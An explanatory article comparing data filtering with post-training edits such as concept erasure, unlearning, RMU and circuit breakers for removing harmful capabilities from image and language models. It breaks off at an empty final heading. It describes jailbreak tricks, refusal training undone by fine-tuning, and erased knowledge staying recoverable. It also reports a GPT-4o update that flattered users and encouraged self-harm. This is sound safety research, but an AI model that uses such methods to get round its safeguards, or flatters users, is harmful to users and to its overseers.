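# Editing a Trained Model or Curating Its Training Data: Two Ways to Remove Harmful Capabilities

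## What does it mean to edit a model instead of curating its data?

Generative AI models, which produce text or images on request, can create material that their developers do not want, such as sexual images of real people, copies of a living artist's style, or advice on making biological weapons. A developer who wants to remove such a capability can act before or after training. Data filtering, one form of data curation, removes selected material from the training set so that the model never learns from it. A post-hoc edit changes the weights of a trained model to remove the capability without retraining from scratch. The edit often takes minutes or hours of computing, while retraining on cleaned data can take months.

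### How a model gets its abilities

A generative model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the network makes a prediction from each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction less wrong. After enough rounds, the network has learned patterns that nobody wrote into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a model that has processed enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry to recognise new poems in the style and write some of its own. The weights contain no entry labelled "romantic poetry" that someone could delete, so an ability is much harder to remove than a file.

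Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage, when developers train the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a small dataset, for instance to adapt it to legal drafting, and it needs a tiny fraction of the computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is then hard to remove or change much. If they are right, filtering the data has an advantage over editing the model, because it acts at the stage when the model would learn the harmful knowledge.

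Models learn harmful abilities the same way they learn useful ones, from their training data. A model trained on virology papers may be better at helping with dangerous biology, and an image generator trained on pictures of nude people can be used to make fake nudes of specific, real people.

Different kinds of model learn to predict different things. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. For a text-to-image diffusion model, developers add random noise to a captioned picture and train the network to predict the noise they added. Training minimizes the average of $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy picture at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. To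 make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image is left. A separate component, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide every step.

A diffusion model can therefore produce a subject either because the prompt names it or through visual association, as when a prompt for a beach scene yields an undressed figure. Anyone removing the subject has to consider both. Image and language models are less separate than they were. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the architecture of a model that also handles text. Research on removing capabilities still mostly treats the two kinds of model separately.

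### Edits, refusals and filters

Edits to a trained model have different names in image-model and language-model research. Concept erasure stops an image model from producing a chosen subject, style or kind of content. Unlearning, a term used mostly for language models, tries to remove chosen knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It usually relies on a forget set, whose effect the editor wants to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before.

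When a model doesn't provide something forbidden, a user can't tell from the outside whether it has been edited. It may instead have had refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. The model keeps the knowledge it declines to share, and people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that bring it out, for example by putting the request in Morse code or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top, and a little more fine-tuning can bring the old capability back. Many edits are themselves a kind of fine-tuning, so they may have the same weakness, even though they are meant to remove the capability rather than change the answer.

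The cause may also lie outside the model, in a filter on prompts or outputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a current example. One language model vets each request before it reaches the image generator, and a second monitor checks the input text and pictures, then the finished image. OpenAI tested the system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. In the sexual category, with the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the checks blocked 89.1% of attempts, another 10.4% produced an acceptable picture, and 0.52% got a forbidden one through. These figures describe the whole system and don't show what the generator would draw with the checks switched off. That matters less while only OpenAI runs the generator. The company also filters its training data, so a developer can use several of these safeguards at once. Data filtering changes what the model learns, while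 an output filter leaves the capability in the weights and checks what the model produces.

### The Stable Diffusion versions

The choice between filtering and editing took shape around one image model, Stable Diffusion. CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, led the development of its first version, which came out in 2022. The developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, an index of some five billion captioned images from the web. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the dataset "contains adult material and is not fit for product use" without additional safety mechanisms. The developers did filter the images for later checkpoints of version 1, but by size, estimated attractiveness and the likelihood of a watermark. They also bundled a simple output filter with the model to catch explicit pictures. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues,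 2023) points out that users could easily disable this filter because the code and weights were both public.

For version 2.0, in November 2022, Stability AI intervened earlier in the process, at the training data. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced that the data excluded adult content caught by LAION's automatic classifier. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained the new model from scratch instead of modifying the old one, and set the classifier to a level they describe as conservative.

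Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child protection as the reason. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported his argument that an open model could not contain both children and explicit content, so one had to be removed. Ordinary photographs of children are harmless and adult pornography may be legal, but a model trained on both may be able to combine them. When some users complained of censorship, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune explicit material back in, and that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. He meant this as reassurance, but he was also conceding that anyone willing to do some extra training could add the capability despite the filtering.

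The filter also weakened abilities that nobody had wanted to remove. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, it loosened the filter and fine-tuned 2.0 on the fuller data. But the filter did not cause every complaint about 2.0. Stability AI had also switched to a different text encoder, so comparing versions 1 and 2 does not isolate the effect of data filtering. Mostaque blamed the new encoder when prompts for the style of the game artist Greg Rutkowski stopped working.

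Gandikota and colleagues proposed editing the weights instead. They argued that retraining a model to fix a problem found after training takes a great deal of computation (150,000 hours of processor time for version 2.0, by their figure), and in this case it had not fully worked, since 2.0 still produced explicit images. Their method fine-tunes an existing model away from a concept, using only a short written description of it. They wrote in their abstract that erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and claimed that the edited weights would be safe to distribute. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that erasure is difficult to circumvent. Later sections test the claim.

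### Open and closed weights

This is a strong claim because someone who has a model's weights can do much more with it than someone who can only chat with it. A closed-weight model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter.

The first difference is that a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and ready to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

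Stable Diffusion is a less hypothetical case. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which examined child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset. He detected many hundreds of instances by comparing the dataset with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, among other methods. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links removed. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported Thiel's view that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" too. That same week, the company Runway had removed one of them, an older and lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone can still get an identical file from the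 same site through Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archival copy that Comfy-Org says it keeps for purposes such as testing old models.

The second difference is that whoever holds the weights can change them. They can easily delete an output filter, and they can undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model. The developer of an open model therefore has to rely on what is or is not in the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through their service, but they can watch what the customers do and stop it. This difference matters more as open models improve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months.

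### Four tests

Four things decide how good a removal is, whichever route the developer took: cost, completeness, durability and side effects.

A comparison of the two methods includes the computing and human labour each requires, and also the work of fixing a mistake. Casper and colleagues note that developers may discover bad data curation only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain from scratch. Someone who edits a model and gets a poor result can restore the original weights and try again the same day.

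Completeness of removal means how little of the capability remains in the released model. An easy test is to ask for the forbidden thing by name. Harder tests use prompts that never mention it, or prompts that an attacker has tuned to get past the safeguard. Testing for weapons knowledge could itself be dangerous, so researchers usually measure a harmless or less harmful proxy capability instead. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, use exam questions on biology closely related to weapons work. A low score on such questions is good evidence that the model lacks the proxy capability, but weaker evidence that it lacks the weapons knowledge itself.

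A removal that is complete at release can be undone a week later, so it also needs to be tested for durability. Some people fine-tune a model adversarially, to bring the capability back. Others fine-tune it for an unrelated, benign purpose and may revive the capability without noticing. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning, of either kind, that a removal survives. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so it is more useful to measure how many training steps and how much text or how many images an attacker needs. These amounts can be compared with what it takes to train the same capability into a model that never had it. If the edited model relearns the capability much faster, the edit did not remove it completely.

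Side effects are the abilities that are lost along with the target. One example is the loss of images of people from Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data, and another would be an edit against Van Gogh's style that also weakens other painters' styles. Better tools can reduce such losses. But when the same knowledge has both good and harmful uses, some loss is unavoidable if the removal succeeds. A model that knows too little virology to help an attacker will also be a worse tutor for a medical student.

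## How does an edit remove a capability after training?

Most post-hoc edits find a model's new weights by fine-tuning, while a smaller group calculates them in a single step with a formula. Either way, the editor has to choose what the model should produce instead of harmful output, which weights to change, and how to preserve the model's other abilities.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues called their 2023 method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), and researchers still measure new methods against it. Its starting point is a formula for which pictures the edited model should make less often. Call the original weights $\theta^*$ and the edited ones $\theta$. Then $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces a picture $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that this picture shows the concept $c$, for example Van Gogh's style. The edited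 model should follow

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, one with a 90% chance of counting as a Van Gogh and one with a 10% chance. With $\eta = 1$, the edited model should produce the second picture nine times as often as the first, and with $\eta = 2$, 81 times as often.

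Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole picture, but a diffusion model doesn't need it. It needs only the slope of the log probability, $\nabla \log P(x)$, which gives the direction in which a small change makes the picture more probable. To find the slope for the edited model, take the logarithm of the formula and replace $P(c \mid x)$, using Bayes' rule, with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. The term $P(c)$ is the same for every picture, so it has no slope and drops out. This leaves

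$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

At any given noise level, the noise that a diffusion model predicts is this slope multiplied by a fixed negative number. The same combination therefore works for noise predictions, and it becomes the training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

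Here $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)$ is the original model's noise prediction without a prompt, and the bracket is what the concept's name adds to that prediction. At each step of making a picture, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. ESD reverses the sign of the concept's difference and trains the weights so that the model predicts the result.

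A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose that for some half-finished picture, the original model predicts noise of (0.20, −0.10) without a prompt and (0.50, 0.30) with the prompt "Van Gogh". Adding the name changes the prediction by (0.30, 0.40). With $\eta = 1$, the target is (0.20, −0.10) − (0.30, 0.40) = (−0.10, −0.50). The model under edit begins as a copy of the original, so at first it predicts (0.50, 0.30) for this prompt, and its squared error is 0.60² + 0.80² = 1.00. Fine-tuning reduces the error until the name pushes the picture away from the style about as strongly as it used to push towards it. With $\eta = 3$, the target would be (−0.70, −1.30), which is three times as far from the unprompted prediction.

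The procedure needs two copies of the model, a frozen teacher and a student whose weights change. The student starts from noise and makes a partly finished picture from the prompt "Van Gogh". The teacher predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name in the prompt and once without it. The formula combines the two predictions into a target, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its own prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, using one picture each time. The teacher has to stay frozen because the target depends on the difference between its two predictions, which would soon stop representing Van Gogh's style if the teacher changed along with the student.

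The editor supplies only the name and doesn't have to collect any paintings, since both the practice pictures and the targets come from the model itself. This is an advantage when a capability comes from an unknown part of billions of training images, because the editor doesn't have to find the images responsible. But the edit removes only what the name adds to the prediction, which may be less than the whole concept. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", the model tended to lose the crosses and keep the buildings. An image classifier still recognised 54.2% of its church pictures, compared with 73.8% before the edit.

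Raising $\eta$ erases the concept more thoroughly but also does more damage to unrelated images. When the concept was nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% of cases and lowered accuracy by 34%.

### Which layers to change

The prompt enters Stable Diffusion's image network through its cross-attention layers. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. I will write this vector as $c$, the same symbol I use for the concept. A cross-attention layer multiplies it by two weight matrices to get a key, $k = W_k c$, and a value, $v = W_v c$. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a third vector, the query. Where a query matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding value to that region. Roughly, the key determines where in the picture a word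 has its effect, and the value determines what it contributes.

The other layers do not receive the prompt directly. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed to the car's features in both pictures, while cross-attention contributed only when the prompt included the word.

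An editor can use this difference to choose which layers to change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly alters how the model responds to a name. ESD-u changes the other layers, so it alters what the model draws regardless of the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, other painters' styles also lost some of their features, while ESD-x left them mostly intact. They preferred ESD-u for removing nudity because many prompts that produce it don't mention it.

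Even ESD-x has some effect beyond the exact words erased. In one experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for the tower by its usual name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average.

### Edits by formula

Because every word passes through $W_k$ and $W_v$, an editor can also change a word's meaning by recalculating these two matrices, without any training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, developed the best-known method of this kind, UCE. It looks for a new matrix $W$ that minimises

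$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the set of concepts to erase and $P$ the set to preserve. The target $v_i^*$ is $W^{\text{old}} c_*$, the old matrix's output for a harmless replacement. For example, the replacement can be "art" when erasing the style of the painter Kelly McKernan, or the empty prompt when erasing nudity. The first sum is small when the name of each erased concept gives the same output as its replacement, and the second is small when the names of preserved concepts give the same output as before the edit.

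This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points on a graph, and it has an exact solution. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the vectors of all the concepts, erased and preserved, and let the columns of $Y$ be the outputs wanted for them, in the same order. The new matrix is then

$$W = Y X^T (X X^T)^{-1}$$

In Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the editor solves an equation for new key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer and replaces the old matrices with them, which takes less than a minute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes UCE among the methods it compares, partly because UCE works with different model designs.

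One matrix has to meet all these demands, and when they conflict, the formula can only find a compromise. In a test with 1,000 artists, UCE could erase about 100 and preserve the rest with little loss of quality. When it erased 500, the pictures deteriorated badly, and FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from a set of reference pictures, rose from 14.5 in the original model to 72.4.

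Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, blame such damage on the fact that UCE adds something to the weights, replacing $W$ with $W + \Delta$. The weights of each neuron, or computing unit, form a vector with a length and a direction, and an addition can change both, along with the angles between neurons. To find out which of these matters, Sun and colleagues altered a model's key and value matrices in three ways and used it to generate pictures of a cat. Halving all the weights hardly changed the cat. Rotating all the neurons together by a small angle clearly changed what the model drew but didn't harm the picture's quality. Rotating each neuron separately ruined the quality. They concluded that a concept's meaning lies mainly in the neurons' directions, and that image quality depends on the angles between neurons. A demonstration with one concept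 is weak evidence for a general rule, but it led to an edit that worked well in larger tests.

Instead of adding to $W$, their method multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix $P$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors and keeps their lengths and the angles between them. In the simplest version, the editor looks for the $P$ that minimises

$$\lVert P W C_1 - W C_* \rVert^2 + \lVert P W C_0 - W C_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } P^T P = I$$

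$C_1$ contains the vectors of the concepts to erase, $C_*$ the vectors of their replacements, and $C_0$ the vectors of the concepts to keep. As in UCE, the first term moves the erased concepts onto their replacements, and the second term keeps the other concepts in place. The condition on the right allows only rotations and reflections.

There is a standard way to find the rotation that best fits one set of points onto another. The matrix $A = [WC_1, WC_0]$ holds the outputs before the edit side by side, and $B = [WC_*, WC_0]$ holds the desired outputs. Singular value decomposition splits $M = BA^T$ into $U \Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ only stretches. Dropping $\Sigma$ gives the best-fitting rotation, $P = UV^T$.

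Matching each erased concept exactly to its own replacement creates conflicts when there are many concepts to erase. Sun and colleagues therefore rotate the whole space spanned by the erased concepts' vectors together, towards the space of the replacements. After they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way, a face detector recognised the erased celebrities in 3.4% of pictures and the celebrities they wanted to keep in 94.4%. With UCE, the figures were 58.7% and 76.8%. With ESD, the detector recognised the celebrities they wanted to keep in only 24.2% of pictures. A drawback of the rotation is that the model may draw something between the erased concept and its replacement.

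Some newer image generators, such as FLUX.1 dev, have no separate cross-attention layers. Sun and colleagues instead edited the FLUX.1 dev layers that process the prompt's vectors, and still erased Mickey Mouse and Van Gogh's style. So the idea does not depend on Stable Diffusion's design, although an editor has to find suitable layers in each new design.

Removing a concept without harming related ones is hard, whatever formula is used. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, point out that the vector for one cartoon character also contains features shared by other cartoon characters, so removing the whole vector harms those characters too. Their method compares the target with a few concepts worth keeping and removes mainly the features distinctive to the target. But it intervenes while the model is generating a picture and leaves the weights unchanged, so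 it is not an edit in the sense used here, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

### Edits to language models

The simplest way to make a language model forget a text is to turn its training around. Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Gradient ascent changes them in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

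$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the step. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed this for private information that models had memorised. Larger models could forget the chosen passages with little or no loss in their general performance.

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the unwanted text, and that loss has no upper limit. The loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. When $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the loss rises from 0.7 to 6.9, and at one in a million it reaches 13.8. The algorithm can therefore keep making the text less likely long after the model has stopped reproducing it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the result as "catastrophic collapse", in which the model's usefulness quickly dropped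 to zero and its output became gibberish. The paper's alternative, NPO, uses a loss that pushes the model away from the text more slowly. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) mixes in safe answers for the model to move towards.

Slower steps don't solve a more basic problem, which the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains: gradient ascent is not the inverse of training. The model had different weights when it first learned from a text, and it has since learned from a great deal of other material, so a step uphill from the finished weights does not reverse the original updates. The model may end up giving the text a low probability but still be very different from a model that never saw it.

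Later methods act on the model's internal state rather than on its output. Each layer of a language model computes a vector for every token in the text, called the token's representation or activation, and passes it to the next layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) makes these vectors useless when the text is about a forbidden subject.

RMU comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also created a test for it. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry that are close to weapons knowledge but not themselves sensitive. One version of the paper calls the method CUT. It compares the model's representations of "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushes the forget set in the direction from expert to novice. The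 form that became standard does without this comparison and uses a random direction. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets it out in detail. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the representation at one chosen layer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - r u \rVert^2}_{\text{forget loss}} + \alpha\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta^*}(x) \rVert^2}_{\text{retain loss}}$$

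The target vector has length $r$ and a random direction $u$, which the editor picks once and keeps fixed. The forget loss pulls the representation of every token in the forget set towards this meaningless vector. The retain loss keeps the representations of harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives an example of why this works. Suppose a model should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If RMU moves all the tokens about both parents to the same vector, the later layers receive identical information about the two and can no longer give different answers. The model may then assign both parents the same job or none.

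According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), the method works when the target vector, of length $r$, is longer than the forget set's original representations. The right $r$ differs from layer to layer, and the paper proposes a variant that sets it automatically from the original lengths.

Li and colleagues found that they only needed to change three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. When they tested CUT on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, its score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its average score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in introductory virology and computer security fell by a large amount. This was partly because the retain set consisted of general Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also prepared biology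 and computing texts, but the edit worked better without them, because text close to the forget set could teach the model the unwanted knowledge again.

Circuit breaking uses a pair of losses similar to RMU's, but it is meant to interrupt a model as it begins to write something harmful rather than to target a field of knowledge. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the internal states that produce a harmful answer are much the same whatever the phrasing. An edit to those states should therefore work against attacks that the editor has never seen.

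Their main version, Representation Rerouting, trains the model until its new representation of a harmful text is at right angles to the original one, so it needs no random target. It compares the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a representation had only two numbers, the edit might turn (3, 4) into (4, −3). The vector's length stays the same, but the similarity is zero, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The loss ignores negative values, so turning the vector further doesn't reduce it. A second loss, as in RMU, keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts it until the two losses count equally.

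The training texts matter as much as the loss. A model with refusal training would decline most harmful requests, so the harmful states would never arise. Zou and colleagues therefore often left out the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. They also added examples of proper refusals to the harmless texts so that the model would keep refusing. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests under a range of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The attacks manipulated the prompt or the model's internal state and did not include fine-tuning.

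### Blocked access or a lost capability?

All these edits leave much of the original network in place. UCE changes what a painter's name refers to but leaves every layer that can draw in the painter's style unchanged. The rotation in orthogonal concept erasure is exactly reversible, since multiplying $PW$ by $P^T$ gives back $W$. RMU feeds useless vectors to the later layers but does not change their weights. An edit may therefore stop a request from reaching a capability without removing the capability from the model. This looks the same as removal to a user with ordinary prompts, but the difference appears when someone finds another way to reach the capability or fine-tunes the model.

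The derivation of ESD has this kind of gap. Its goal is to lower $P_\theta(x)$, the probability of a picture regardless of the prompt, for pictures of the concept. But the training target applies only to $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, the prediction when the prompt names the concept. Nothing in the target directly requires the model to change what it generates when the prompt doesn't name the concept. Changes to shared layers may affect other prompts, as they do in ESD-u, but only as a by-product.

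Researchers had good reason to expect this problem in any edit that relies on fine-tuning. The "wrapper" finding mentioned earlier comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small language models on artificial tasks, where they could check exactly what a model had learned. One model learned to count how often certain letters, such as "a", occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that mostly contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so it could usually get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. The fine-tuned model did badly at its old task, but the ability returned when they removed just 5 to 15 neurons. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's representations, could also still read off the number of "a"s. The model was still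 doing the old count, and fine-tuning had added a small computation that hid it.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models on short children's stories with and without plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. For comparison, they trained another model only on stories without twists. Under one form of fine-tuning, a classifier found twists in 12% of the edited model's stories, the same share as in the comparison model's. Jain and colleagues then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the edited model used a twist in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. The edited model had evidently kept something that made relearning faster.

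The models were tiny, and the fine-tuning was simpler than RMU or circuit breaking. Larger training steps also changed the old abilities more than small ones did. The experiments show that a capability can survive an edit that seems to remove it, but not that this always happens.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask the same question about image models. They distinguish avoidance, where the edit steers the model away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, where the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept under any guidance. In their account, avoidance disrupts the guidance, so a prompt for the erased concept should produce varied and rather aimless pictures. After destruction, the guidance still points to the old concept, so the model should draw the closest thing it still can.

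Lu and colleagues tested this by tracking how the pictures changed as an edit grew stronger. Under ESD, a prompt for the erased concept produced a variety of pictures, much as if there had been no prompt. Under gradient ascent, the pictures tended to settle on one consistent substitute. The researchers also had the original model do the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and an edited model do the rest. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 42.7% of the pictures finished by UCE models, 32.5% to 37.8% of those finished by the two forms of ESD, and 1.1% of those finished by gradient ascent models. Lu and colleagues class UCE and ESD as avoidance and gradient ascent as closer to destruction.

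Destroying a concept also damaged unrelated ones. On unrelated concepts, the classifier recognised 75.0% of the pictures from UCE models but only 52.2% of those from models edited by gradient ascent. The two kinds of edit also aren't perfectly distinct. Some methods resisted one test and failed another, and Lu and colleagues could sometimes bring back an erased church, even after gradient ascent, by adding extra noise during generation. Their study covered ten objects and three art styles, so it doesn't show how abstract concepts such as violence would behave.

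Early evidence for language models was more encouraging. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the models they edited with CUT, and the probes answered the WMDP questions only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that the edit had done more than hide the knowledge. However, a linear probe finds only information that is laid out in a simple way, so it can miss knowledge that a different method or a little more training would bring out.

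Work from 2026 points more towards blocked access to knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's representations layer by layer before and after unlearning. They hardly differed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output, which suggests that the edit mainly changed how the model turns its knowledge into words. RMU acts at an earlier layer, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that much of its effect falls on the directions in which representations vary most, where further training easily reverses changes. The paper proposes concentrating the edit on directions in which they vary less.

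The broadest of these studies, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), examined 398 saved versions of models edited with eight unlearning methods. It introduces a measure called J-Access, which estimates how much of the knowledge that was meant to be removed is still accessible inside a model. Models that no longer gave the answers often still scored high, and the score predicted how much knowledge an attack would later recover. Training models to score low reduced the score but did not remove the knowledge, and in some cases it may have increased the risk of recovery.

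## How is harmful material filtered out before training?

Data filtering is meant to avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the model from learning harmful material. Finding that material is the hard part, because a pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, far too many for people to read. Developers therefore need software that uses little enough computation to run on every document.

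### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train a language model that knew little about the biology closest to weapons work. They had about 410 million web documents for the main part of pretraining, and a smaller collection with many scientific papers for annealing, a final stage that uses higher-quality, more specialised text. Their filter checks every document against a list of keywords, then runs a slower classifier on only the flagged documents.

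Both stages depend on a reference set of examples. For WMDP, Li and colleagues collected a forget set of 24,453 papers on biology relevant to weapons, along with 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the forget-set papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and had it extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then had the model check whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, and kept those for which forget-set papers made up at least 40% of occurrences. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly" but also "bioinformatics".

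A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks. This simple text search cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The rest can go on to the classifier, ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The reference papers alone would have trained it poorly, because dangerous information on the web might also appear in lectures or exam questions. The researchers therefore had another model rewrite papers in these forms, and they added web documents that Llama had labelled.

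O'Brien and colleagues illustrate a simplified version of the process, in which one listed term is enough to flag a sentence, with three examples. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no listed term, so it stays. Advice to cover your cough mentions pathogens, so it goes to the classifier, which lets it through. A sentence that starts to explain how to create a pathogen also goes to the classifier, which rejects it.

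The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set this threshold at 0.0105, so even a low score was enough for removal. At that threshold, the two stages together removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

The main experiments compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document that contained two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining and used the classifier only in annealing, so it was still strict for most of the training. The researchers replaced what the weak filter removed from the annealing data with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved,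 to keep the amount of science about the same. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not its data was filtered. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even when the researchers used the classifier throughout.

### Filtering single passages

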